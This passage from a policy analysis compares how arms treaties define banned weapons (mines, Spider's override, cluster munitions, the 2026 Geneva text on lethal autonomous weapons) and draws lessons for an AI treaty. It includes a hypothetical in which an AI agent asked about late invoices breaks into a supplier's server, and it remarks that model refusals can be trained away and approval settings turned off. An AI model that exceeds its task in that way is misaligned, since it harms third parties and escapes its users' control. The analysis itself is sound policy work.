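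The ICRC has the stronger argument. Either a person or a vehicle can set off a mine whose wire fires at a pull of two kilograms, so it is hard to describe the mine as designed for vehicles "as opposed to" people. But Britain was right that a test based on capability alone has no natural limit, and some governments supplied one. Canada said that a pressure of less than 150 kilograms should not set off an anti-vehicle mine, and Zambia put the same figure into its law. A seminar of experts in 2001 also recommended a minimum pressure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices*.

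By 2006 the parties still had no common understanding of the word, but they disagreed less about which mines to keep, and many had acted without waiting for agreement on its meaning. Hungary withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service, Slovakia began destroying nearly 9,000, and Sweden forbade its soldiers to take two types of vehicle mine out of storage without removing the tripwires. Even Britain had said that it would not accept tripwires, breakwires or tilt rods on anti-tank mines.

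### The Claymore, lawful or banned according to the trigger

A Claymore mine stands above the ground and throws fragments in one direction. According to Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines*, the fragments normally fly 40 to 60 metres across an arc of 60 degrees, and in US Army tests the danger range was as high as 300 metres. The United States has made millions of Claymores since 1960, and other countries have copied the design.

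A soldier can fire a Claymore from a distance by an electrical signal or attach a tripwire for a victim to set off. A Claymore that the soldier fires falls outside Article 2 because a victim's presence or contact does not explode it. The treaty bans a Claymore with a tripwire, even though the explosive, fragments and case are identical. American officials relied on this distinction in 2022, when they said that the Claymores they had sent to Ukraine had "a person in the loop" to detonate them, as Landmine Monitor's *United States* reports.

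The treatment of Claymores is hard to reconcile with the deletion of "primarily". Manufacturers often pack the mine with parts for both command and tripwire detonation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006). A mine that comes with a tripwire fuze seems to be designed partly for a victim to set off. Britain accepted that the treaty bans a mine if detonation by a victim is "any part of the design purpose", yet it keeps Claymores. The parties have in effect treated the mine and the tripwire fuze as separate objects, so that a soldier creates a banned weapon only by joining them.

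States have dealt with the fuzes in different ways. Some armies have altered the mine so that it accepts only electric detonation, and others have destroyed the tripwire parts. Belarus decided to convert more than 200,000 OZM-72 mines, which jump into the air before they explode and can also be set off either electrically or by tripwire. Latvia only promised not to use its Soviet-designed equivalents of the Claymore as anti-personnel mines, which amounts to a conduct rule. Human Rights Watch (2007) told one of the treaty's meetings that officials who had chaired them had urged states to remove the tripwire option permanently and to instruct their soldiers. In 2006, 28 parties said they kept such mines, 29 said they did not, and the other 95 had not declared either way.

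The CCW protocol is more lenient and sets numerical limits. It lets an army leave tripwired Claymores outside a fenced area for up to 72 hours if their fragments fly in an arc of less than 90 degrees, the unit that placed them stays close by, and soldiers keep civilians out.

### Spider and its software switch

Spider came out of an American search for a replacement for older anti-personnel mines. In its standard mode, as Human Rights Watch (2006) described it, a soldier at a control unit supervises up to 84 munitions, which spread a web of tripwires over an area. When somebody touches a wire, the soldier decides whether to fire. In this mode, Spider is not an anti-personnel mine under the treaty.

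The planned system also had a "battlefield override", which let the munitions fire on their own when somebody touched a wire. In a 2001 report to Congress, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the Pentagon called this "a software feature". The heads of the armed services wanted it because they thought Spider could not cope with battlefield conditions and enemy electronic countermeasures without it. Presumably they expected an enemy to jam the link between the soldier and the munitions.

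The National Academies report *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) applied the Ottawa definition to such systems and concluded that compliance would depend on whether the design included the switch, which it called "highly contentious". On this view, a Spider with the switch would break the treaty even if no soldier ever turned it on, which is stricter than the parties' treatment of the Claymore. The two are treated differently because a soldier needs a tripwire fuze to make a Claymore fire at a victim's touch, while Spider's operator would have needed only to change a setting.

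The United States has never joined the treaty, so the pressure came from Congress, which held up the production decision due in December 2005 until the Army had reviewed the possible indiscriminate effects of new landmines. In 2006 two senators, Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter, proposed a law against buying any weapon designed to be set off by its victims. By 2008 the Army had removed the autonomous mode because of congressional interest and budget decisions, according to *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a report by the Pentagon's test office. The Army also signed a two-year contract to find ways to make up for losing that mode. The next year's edition of *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* reports that 66 partial systems went to three brigades in Afghanistan, all with a soldier in control.

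In 2018, while testing an upgrade to Spider, the Army still distinguished it from "victim-activated systems". C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepted the distinction as long as a human stays in control and somebody collects the munitions afterwards.

An inspector can check whether an army's Claymores are lawful by looking for tripwire fuzes. With Spider, she would find the same tripwires and launchers whether or not the system was lawful. She would have to read the code and then confirm that the army had no other version ready to install. Congress did not face this difficulty because it controlled the Army's budget and could demand explanations, powers that foreign inspectors lack.

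### Blinding lasers and cluster bombs

Two other treaties have tried to make design tests more exact. One is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, which covers laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their ..." to cause permanent blindness. It protects people using the naked eye or ordinary glasses, but not a soldier looking through binoculars. The wording avoids the trouble with "primarily", because a weapon designed both to burn out sensors and to blind soldiers is covered even if sensors are its main target.

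The word "specifically", by contrast, narrows the ban. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol excludes blindness that is a side effect of such legitimate uses. The protocol also bans only use and transfer, so a state may develop and keep a blinding laser. Still, governments agreed to the ban before armies had used these weapons widely, which Maslen and Herby saw as a basis for hope.

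The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it.

These features are proxies for two harms, the spread of explosions over a wide area and the duds that kill people later. An older American artillery shell that scatters 88 small grenades fails all five conditions. The German SMArt 155 shell, which carries two submunitions that each search for a single armoured vehicle, meets them all. People can dispute whether the conditions protect civilians well enough, because a self-destruct mechanism can fail. Anyone who takes the shell apart can check most of the conditions,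 but a tester has to fire some submunitions to check that they can detect a target.

### The states that left

Finland and Poland have followed the three Baltic states out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five governments cited Russia's war on Ukraine and wanted the option of using the weapon that Article 2 describes, so better wording would not have kept them in. The clear wording may have hastened their departure, because under a vaguer definition a government could have laid mines with sensitive triggers, called them anti-vehicle mines and remained a party.

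The five are still bound by the CCW's amended protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database lists each of them as a party, along with Russia. The 1996 definition, which includes the word "primarily", therefore governs anti-personnel mines on both sides of the border with Russia. The protocol requires states to make these mines detectable and either to fence them or to have them destroy and disable themselves.

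The treaty's drafters planned for a case like Ukraine's. A state may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war is over. The Oslo conference also rejected a request to allow the use of mines "under exceptional circumstances" of national security, because delegates thought such an exception would undermine the treaty. Ukraine has nevertheless declared a suspension of the treaty during the war. Abramson notes that the treaty has no provision for suspension, and Canada and the UN have objected.

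The United States had limited its use of mines as a matter of policy, but on 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a Department of War memo that revoked the 2022 policy, removed its geographic restrictions and ordered a new policy within 90 days. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines among the causes.

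An AI treaty could come under similar pressure, and its other members would have less time to respond. A government that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty after destroying its stocks has to buy or make new mines, and its neighbours can watch it do so during the months of notice. A government that had secretly kept a copy of a banned model could run it on the day it left.

### What an AI developer has designed

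A ban on AI models "primarily designed" to attack computer networks would miss almost every model that can do so, because developers build general models mainly to write, answer questions and program. Some cybercrime laws are similarly limited to tools "designed or adapted primarily" for crime.

Without the word "primarily", the test would cover some of these models. If a developer rewards a general model in training for successful break-ins, attacking networks is one of the things it has designed the model to do. This case would fit the wording of the laser protocol, which covers a weapon if blinding is "one of" its combat functions. The evidence would be in the training examples the developer chose, the tasks it rewarded and its instructions to staff. An inspector can find a mine's trigger by taking the mine apart, but she cannot learn from a model's weights alone which skills the developer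 wanted.

The design test is harder to apply to skills that nobody planned. If DeepLearning.AI's account of Claude Mythos Preview is right, the model's hacking skill grew out of training in coding and reasoning. That skill would fall outside a ban under the French reading of "designed" but inside it under the ICRC's. The ICRC's reading would cover it because the ability results from how the developer built the model, whatever the developer intended.

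The ICRC's reading works for mines because a technician can test a trigger against a figure such as 150 kilograms. No equivalent figure exists for hacking skill, and an evaluation cannot readily supply one because its result depends on how the testers set it up. Reading "designed" as broadly as the ICRC does would in practice mean applying a capability test. The GGE in Geneva has openly moved to a capability test for LAWS and rejected design wording.

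The idea of harm triggered by an innocent act may apply better to AI. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why a supplier's invoices are late, and the agent breaks into the supplier's server to look. The person who made the request is like the farmer who trips over the mine. A treaty could ban systems that respond to ordinary requests by attacking networks, and testers could check for this by giving a system thousands of ordinary requests. They would miss rare failures, but they would not have to prove what anyone intended, which was the difficulty in applying the purpose test to such systems. Deliberate misuse would need a different rule, because this one would not cover a user who asks for a break-in.

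Many AI agents that write and run code ask the user to approve each command, but have a setting, like Spider's override, that lets them continue without approval. If a treaty banned only systems that attack networks without human approval, changing that setting could turn a lawful system into a banned one. The Army could remove Spider's autonomous mode because it controlled the design and the supply, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can add such a mode even if the developer left it out.

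Later training raises the same difficulty for the model as a whole. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is most like removing the tripwire fuzes from an army's Claymores and keeping the mines. Once the army has destroyed a fuze, its soldiers need to obtain another, but anyone with the model weights can train the refusals away, or add a skill the developer never built, on a private machine.

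The Oslo negotiators treated a person who adapts a device into an anti-personnel mine the same way as a factory that makes one. Canada's statute makes this explicit by covering mines that are "designed, altered or intended" for a person to set off. An AI treaty would also need a word like "altered" to cover anyone who fine-tunes a harmless model into an attack tool.

The original developer's responsibility would then depend on the rule against assistance. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to assist anyone "in any way" to do what it bans, which according to Maslen and Herby covers granting a licence to manufacture mines. Canada declared that merely taking part in a UN operation alongside a state that uses mines does not count as assistance. A developer that publishes the weights of a general model gives strangers much of what they need to build an attack tool, without knowing who they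 are or what they will build. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to say whether that counts as assistance.

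## The capability test in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

On 31 August 2026 in Geneva, China asked the GGE to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts of the meetings. Austria had struck the word "primarily" out of the Mine Ban Treaty. The group did not accept China's proposal, and the report it adopted on 4 September (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) uses a capability test.

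The group worked by consensus under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who revised a draft called the "rolling text" between rounds of talks. Delegates avoided calling its characterization of LAWS a definition, but others have described it as one. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) carried an AFP report that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons, and the ICRC (2026) called the July draft "a workable and principled definition". Human Rights Watch (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026) judged the final text good enough to start negotiating a treaty. In November, however, the parties agreed only to more talks, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether any new rules would be binding.

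### How the wording changed

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Chair's draft of November 2024 described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technology. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, changed this to a "functionally integrated combination" that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. In June 2026 the Chair moved "functionally integrated" so that it described the technological components instead of the combination.

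The United States told the final session that the phrase "really doesn't work for us", according to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 31 August. It wanted the text to show that the system as a whole finds the targets, not any single component. Britain thought the phrase had no settled meaning. Mexico wanted to keep the phrase because it showed that the parts do not have to be in one machine. That afternoon the Chair replaced it with "operate together" and added a reference to lethal force.

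| Draft | Link between the parts | Test | Killing, in the main sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can" | no mention |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can" | no mention |
| 31 August 2026 | "operate together" | "to" | "with lethal force" |
| 4 September 2026 | "operating together" | "is capable of" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |

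Paragraph 25 of the final report therefore begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect, and of acting "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

### A combination whose parts operate together

France read the June draft as covering both a single unit and a set of components in different places. Pakistan accepted the words "operate together" on the understanding that they cover parts spread across separate units. On these readings, a drone, a radar on a lorry and a targeting program on a distant server can form one weapon system.

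Sari objects that the new phrase no longer limits which parts belong. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not functionally integrated with it, but in ordinary English the two do operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may notice a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm what it is, and a launcher may then fire. Each part's role changes from one strike to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari adds that, since the test is about capability, a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. States that belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must review the legality of new weapons, and on this reading might also have to review radars and databases.

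The Chair had said on 31 August that "operate together" conveyed the same meaning as the old phrase, without a term that delegations understood in different ways. But the United Arab Emirates suspected that the simpler phrase was broader, and India asked for wording that tied the components to the weapons.

Sari seems to be right about the wording, because nothing in the report itself excludes the weather station. The Chair's explanation might still settle a dispute, since lawyers can consult the negotiating record when a text is unclear. Going back to a strict test of necessity would create a different gap. If either of two radars can guide a gun, neither is strictly necessary, so both would fall outside the description.

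### "Capable of" against "designed to"

The main argument about capability was over the words "to" and "can". In the Chair's draft of 31 August, the components operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland warned that readers could take "to" as a reference to design and intent. Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the United States wanted "can" back. Israel preferred "to" because it linked the components more closely to the functions. India, which had earlier proposed "designed to", liked "to" as a middle course.

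China wanted the text to mention design and main function because an autonomous device that only marks or lights up targets might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody, and China did not think this should make it a lethal weapon. Britain had made a similar objection in the dispute over mines. The Chair replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than those they were designed for, such as the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. He added that intentions are not always clear.

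On the evening of 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, the Chair put on record how it should be understood. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The characterization does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals in those terms. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. When he asked whether anybody wished to speak, only Türkiye did. It began by saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25, but later called the characterization descriptive and open to future understandings.

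The statement deals with China's wording, but China's example is still hard to resolve. Paragraph 25 sets no threshold for how likely a death must be before a system counts as capable of causing one. It has no figure comparable to Canada's 150 kilograms for anti-vehicle mines.

### Loss of life

The drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 did not mention killing in the main sentence of the definition, only in stating that a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) remains a LAWS even if its use injures people or destroys objects without killing anyone. South Korea, the United States and others wanted the main sentence to mention lethality. The Chair told Panama that he needed the words "with lethal force" to get consensus.

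Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the description if a civilian lost a limb but survived. Pakistan said it could accept the phrase only if it described the kind of force a system is *able* to apply, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a system was a LAWS until it had fired. The final text follows Pakistan's reasoning in different words. "Capable of" applies to the loss of life too, so a system that could kill still fits the description after an attack that kills no one. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had objected in *Box I* (2025) that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic. That is a fair criticism of the label "lethal", but it is much weaker against a description that treats killing as an ability, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does when it covers chemicals that "can cause death".

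The definition still excludes systems that cannot kill anyone. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Belgium feared that "with lethal force" would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. The final wording may address Belgium's concern slightly better, because an attack on a hospital's computers could result in loss of life without any force in the ordinary sense, though governments would first have to agree that the attacking program is a "weapon".

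### What it means to select a target

"Engage" is military language for attack. "Select" is harder to define. Sari argues in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the group spent two years debating which verbs to list without settling what selection consists of. In NATO practice, selection is a long process. Political guidance sets out which kinds of target are permissible. Analysts find and describe candidates, someone validates them as lawful, and just before the attack the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

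No existing weapon carries out the whole process of selecting a target alone. People choose the category of target, build the profile that the machine matches against, and decide how close a match must be. If "selecting without intervention" means the whole process, paragraph 25 describes no existing weapon, but if it means only the last step, the paragraph covers every weapon that finds its own target within a category people chose. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out both readings and concludes that definitions should depend on how people and machine divide the work.

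The last step matters most legally. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but a person or a machine still has to decide whether the particular vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

Sari wanted the group to drop "identify" and read "select" broadly enough to include it. With three separate verbs, a government could argue that a token human contribution to one of those steps takes a system out of the description, but the group kept all three.

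### Targets that people choose and targets that the system chooses

Subparagraph (a) has two sentences on the human role, which together answer part of Sari's worry. Under the first, a system is still a LAWS if a person only set the possible targets or their characteristics in advance. The second excludes a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets".

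The Chair recorded that a specific group, in the second sentence, is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system decides which objects within a category to attack, the first sentence applies and the system remains a LAWS.

According to Norway, an operator who sends a weapon after the vehicle with a certain licence plate, or after a particular convoy of tanks moving down a road, has determined the target, but one who tells it to attack "enemy combatants" has only named a class. Norway added that an operator who picks three individual combatants in different parts of the battlefield has not determined a "specific group" either, because the three do not belong together in space and time. This is hard to accept, since that operator has chosen each person individually and has left less to the machine than one who points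 at a convoy and lets the weapon pick a tank. Mexico's simpler wording, "the specific target or targets", would have avoided the problem. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", but the Chair thought that this made the word "group" superfluous.

Delegations also disagreed about timing. Brazil and Ireland worried about a weapon that waits for hours, because the operator's judgement about the target becomes outdated. The Chair's draft of 31 August therefore made the exclusion depend on people determining the "moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore answered that nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target can know the exact moment of impact. Türkiye pointed out that a second condition makes the exclusion harder to satisfy and so brings more weapons into the class. Britain proposed the wording "circumstances", and the United States proposed "the timing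 of the attack". The understandings the Chair recorded on 4 September concern who determines the targets and do not mention timing.

### The Phalanx gun

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari writes that it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement.

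Ships carry the Phalanx gun mainly to stop missiles, which have nobody aboard. China's wording would almost certainly have excluded it because it is designed to destroy objects. Under paragraph 25 it is a LAWS because it can also shoot down crewed aircraft. The sailors who switch it on determine a class of targets, roughly anything that approaches the ship in a threatening way, and the gun identifies which objects belong to that class.

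Czechia asked the group to avoid interpretations that automatically include missile defences and similar systems, which have to react within seconds. According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, existing defensive systems were a controversial point throughout the talks. The December draft left the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" for later.

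Whether the description is wrong to cover the Phalanx depends on the consequences of being classed as a LAWS. Paragraph 25 by itself forbids nothing, and other paragraphs determine which systems and uses are unlawful, so a navy can accept that the Phalanx is a LAWS and still keep it. Navies would have a strong complaint if states were forbidden to own any LAWS.

### A loitering munition with a software setting

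A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy, one of Sari's examples, looks for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and attacks when it finds a match. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Its operators need not know where any radar is, so the munition selects its target from within a class and paragraph 25 covers it, at least if the radar has a crew whom the attack could kill.

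Suppose an army buys a different munition with two settings. In the first, a soldier watches the video and picks a vehicle. In the second, the munition attacks any vehicle that matches a stored profile. The munition is capable of the second even when set to the first, so under the main sentence it is always a LAWS. But the second sentence of subparagraph (a) excludes a system "when" people determine the specific target, which they do every time they use the first setting. The two sentences are consistent only if the munition itself remains a LAWS, even in storage, and the exclusion exempts only the attacks in which a soldier picks the vehicle.

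The capability test therefore covers a switch like Spider's "battlefield override" more firmly than a design test does, because nobody has to ask why the manufacturer included it. The test is harder to apply to a setting that the army has not yet installed. If "is capable" includes whatever a software update could add, almost any guided weapon with a camera and a fast enough processor is a LAWS. If it covers only what the weapon can do today, an army can avoid the test by keeping the update on a server and installing it on the first day of a war. The present tense supports the narrower reading, which is also the only practical one. The December draft asked states to review significant modifications to "existing LAWS", which does not cover an update that turns an ordinary munition into a LAWS for the first time.

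### A tool that only recommends targets

Armies also use AI to sort intelligence and suggest whom or what to attack. Sari distinguishes these decision-support systems from autonomous weapons because they apply no force themselves. SIPRI (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute, treats them as a related but separate problem and asks governments to consider whether these systems need their own multilateral process. Australia told the GGE that it did not understand the text as meant to cover support systems that provide information to a LAWS.

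Paragraph 25 does not cover the tool if it prints a list and an officer decides on each attack. This holds even if the officer approves forty suggestions in ten minutes without reading any of them properly, because the text does not specify how much intervention is enough. The December draft's request that states guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, applied only to LAWS. It therefore did not cover the officer's tool, where the habit may matter most.

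The tool's status changes once somebody connects it to a launcher. The two then operate together, and if the software can skip the officer's approval, they are capable of attacking without it. Under Sari's literal reading, the tool might count even before it is connected, since it could feed a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon. The Chair's view that the old meaning survives suggests that it would not.

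### A civilian vision model in a drone

A company trains a model to recognise cars, buses and lorries so that a city can count its traffic. A militia copies the model onto a small drone, adds an explosive charge and writes a few lines of code that steer the drone into the nearest lorry.

Nobody at the company designed a weapon, so a test based only on the model's original design would miss the drone. A rule like the one the Oslo negotiators wrote for improvised mines could fix this by treating the militia as the designer, but paragraph 25 makes such an addition unnecessary. The charge is a weapon, and the model and the steering code are technological components. Because together they can find a lorry and kill its driver, the drone is a LAWS from the moment the militia assembles it.

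The same traffic model on the city's server is not a LAWS, because it is not part of any combination that includes a weapon. If "capable of" were read literally, so that a component counted because it could contribute to an attack, the traffic model would be part of a weapon system wherever it ran, and so would most software that recognises people or vehicles. A sensible definition would count a component only while someone has connected it to a weapon or prepared it for connection.

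### Why capability suits software, and why it catches too much

Most weapons are used much as their designers intended, and the 88-millimetre gun is memorable partly because it was not. Unplanned uses are common with software, because users retrain their copies and connect them to other systems, and general AI models acquire skills that nobody planned. A rule about what the finished system can do applies however it gained the ability, and testers who have the system can check for that ability without the developer's internal documents. France and Bulgaria valued the wording because it does not depend on any particular technology.

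Yet the GGE could rely on capability largely because paragraph 25 also requires the combination to include a weapon, and a warhead or a gun has few peaceful uses. Drafters who borrowed the test for general AI models would lose that restriction. A definition covering any model "capable of identifying, selecting and attacking a computer network without human intervention" would include the payroll-repair model too, if it had the skill to break into the hospital.

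The condition about human intervention would not narrow the capability test much for AI. Making a drone autonomous requires building the part that recognises a target and acts on it, but an AI agent usually needs only to have a setting switched off so that a person no longer approves its commands. Nearly every model that could help a human attacker would therefore count as autonomous, except those too unreliable to finish a task alone.

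The exclusion for targets that people choose would work even worse. A security tester who names the client's network has determined the specific target, and so has a criminal who names a particular hospital. The ban would cover neither, but it might cover a model that searches the internet for vulnerable machines to warn their owners. The exclusion does less harm in war because, as France reminded the group, international humanitarian law still governs an attack that paragraph 25 leaves out. The criminal would still face national law, but the treaty would not cover the break-in it was meant to prevent.

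Hacking skill is also a matter of degree. A weapon either can or cannot complete an attack without its operator, at least under stated conditions, but models range from those that can spot a simple coding mistake to those that can take over a browser's engine. A treaty would have to say how much skill makes a model "capable", and a later section discusses how well anyone can measure that. A class this wide could work if the treaty, like paragraph 25, did not forbid anything merely for belonging to the class. But a ban on possessing anything in it would cover most of the leading models and the everyday work people do with them.

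## Prohibiting conduct within a wide class

The GGE's characterization of LAWS covers weapons as different as the Phalanx gun and a militia's home-made drone, but does not prohibit either. Most governments that spoke on the point in Geneva wanted to combine this characterization with a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some systems or uses and set conditions for everything else in the class. The CCW's mines protocol already takes this approach by banning undetectable mines and setting conditions for the others.

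Errors in the definition do less damage under this approach, because a navy whose gun counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system can still keep it. But drafters also have to define the forbidden conduct, and the governments in Geneva found that harder to agree on than the definition of the weapon.

### The prohibitions of December 2025

The text that the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed on by 18 December 2025 contained three prohibitions on use. The first covers any LAWS that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. A drone that dives at any source of heat would be an example, because nobody could aim it at soldiers alone. The second forbids using a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The third forbids using a LAWS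 to target civilians or civilian objects.

Suppose an army has a munition that circles for six hours and attacks any vehicle matching the profile of a rocket launcher. A commander can foresee what it might hit over a desert where she knows that only the enemy drives, but not over a motorway, where she has no idea what will pass in the fifth hour. The second prohibition therefore forbids the motorway attack but allows the desert one. An inspector who examined the munition in its depot could not tell which use the army planned.

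The third prohibition covers only deliberate attacks on civilians. If the munition mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, the commander has not made civilians her target, and any breach would come under the second prohibition or the ordinary duty to take precautions.

Much of this repeats existing law, but that law does not bind all states equally. Additional Protocol I already forbids weapons and methods whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, but the United States and Türkiye are not parties to it. The wording of a prohibition in a CCW text therefore matters to them even where other governments see only a restatement.

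### Measures to keep people in control

Under the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that armies use LAWS lawfully, because humanitarian law puts duties on states and people, not machines. If a machine picks the target, a person must still be able to apply the law.

The text listed five measures that states "should" take. They should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the target types, duration, area and number of engagements. They should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. They should ensure that people can switch it off in time or that it can destroy or disable itself.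 They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A commander using the munition over the desert could comply by setting a six-hour limit, a boundary on the map and a maximum of two attacks. She can write these limits into an order, and someone can later compare them with what happened.

### What changed in September 2026

The GGE finished its report in the first week of September, and several of these elements did not survive that week.

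| Matter | December 2025 | September 2026 | States that objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS that cannot comply with the law | "prohibited in all circumstances to use" | apparently "must not be used" | Russia, with sympathy from India |
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | prohibited | missing, according to Brazil | United States |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | states "shall refrain" | deleted | the Chair named none |
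| Legal review of modified systems | states "should" ensure it | missing, according to France | Russia and the United States |
| Systems that change their own mission parameters | states "should" prevent it | missing, according to France | unclear |
| Ethical considerations | states "should" have due regard to them | missing, according to Cuba and Panama | unclear |

On 3 September Russia asked the group to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", which it called a matter of style. Norway conceded that the two versions impose more or less the same obligation, according to the United Nations transcript, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it marks the first tier. Switzerland and Panama added that the CCW's preamble uses the language of prohibition. The next evening Türkiye listed the paragraph among those that contained "must", so Russia seems to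 have got its wording. The change probably does little to weaken the rule, since a UN General Assembly resolution also reaffirms that weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law "must not be used".

The loss of the second prohibition is more serious. The United States said it had consistently raised technical concerns about this paragraph and the one on civilians, and that both overlapped with others. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil said the report fell short of recognising the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba complained that the prohibitions on use had gone altogether, which seems too strong, because France still counted "clear prohibitions" among the report's contents.

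The dropped paragraph on reviewing modified systems matters most for software. An army that buys an artillery shell has the same shell ten years later, but it may update a drone's targeting program every month, and a lawyer who approved the first version knows little about the twentieth. Russia called the paragraph redundant, and the United States said it could not accept it. Britain had found a real flaw in the wording, which asked states to check whether the *modification* complied with the law rather than whether the modified weapon still could. After the session, the United States said the group had needed more time on the review of modifications.

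The draft of 3 September also asked that LAWS be reliable, predictable and traceable, though it no longer required them to be explainable. A delegate from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording and keeping a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that somebody can reconstruct them. Brazil reported that the final text omitted all three requirements. It said every earlier version had contained them, although the December text does not use those words. Austria blamed last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name. Dropping traceability weakens every other rule on use, because a state that keeps no record of what its munition did can deny almost any breach.

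### A minimum quantity of software

In the December text, only the paragraph on manufacture prohibited anything beyond use. States were to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They could keep, acquire or transfer such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and had to destroy them afterwards. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar exception for training.

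The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany and New Zealand were among those who regretted the decision. Germany stated for the record that it would treat the subject as part of any future negotiation.

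Letting a state keep a minimum quantity for training makes sense if the unlawful thing is a machine. An inspector can count thirty drones with an indiscriminate warhead. But suppose the drone and the warhead are both lawful, and the fault lies in a program that makes the drone attack anybody who runs. A state that keeps one copy of the program for a training course could use it to convert ten thousand drones overnight, so limiting the number of copies does not limit the number of drones it can convert.

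Instead of limiting copies, drafters could cap the number of army drones that carry the program, but a technician can wipe a drone before an inspection and reload it later. They could limit access, so that the program runs only in a named laboratory, on computers with no outside connection, for a listed staff. Or they could limit the form in which a state keeps the program, for example to a version that runs only in a simulator. That might be enough for a team designing a jammer to learn how the program reacts. The restriction on form fits the purpose best, though it still depends on the state not keeping the original source code.

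The deleted paragraph had other weaknesses when applied to software. Its list of verbs omitted "develop", the first verb in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although writing a program takes nearly all the effort and manufacturing it only means copying it. The exception for training covered keeping, acquiring and transferring but not manufacturing, so a laboratory that copied the program onto a second computer might have broken the rule. The paragraph also applied only to systems that *cannot* comply with the law, so a state could argue that its program was not covered because it can comply over an empty desert.

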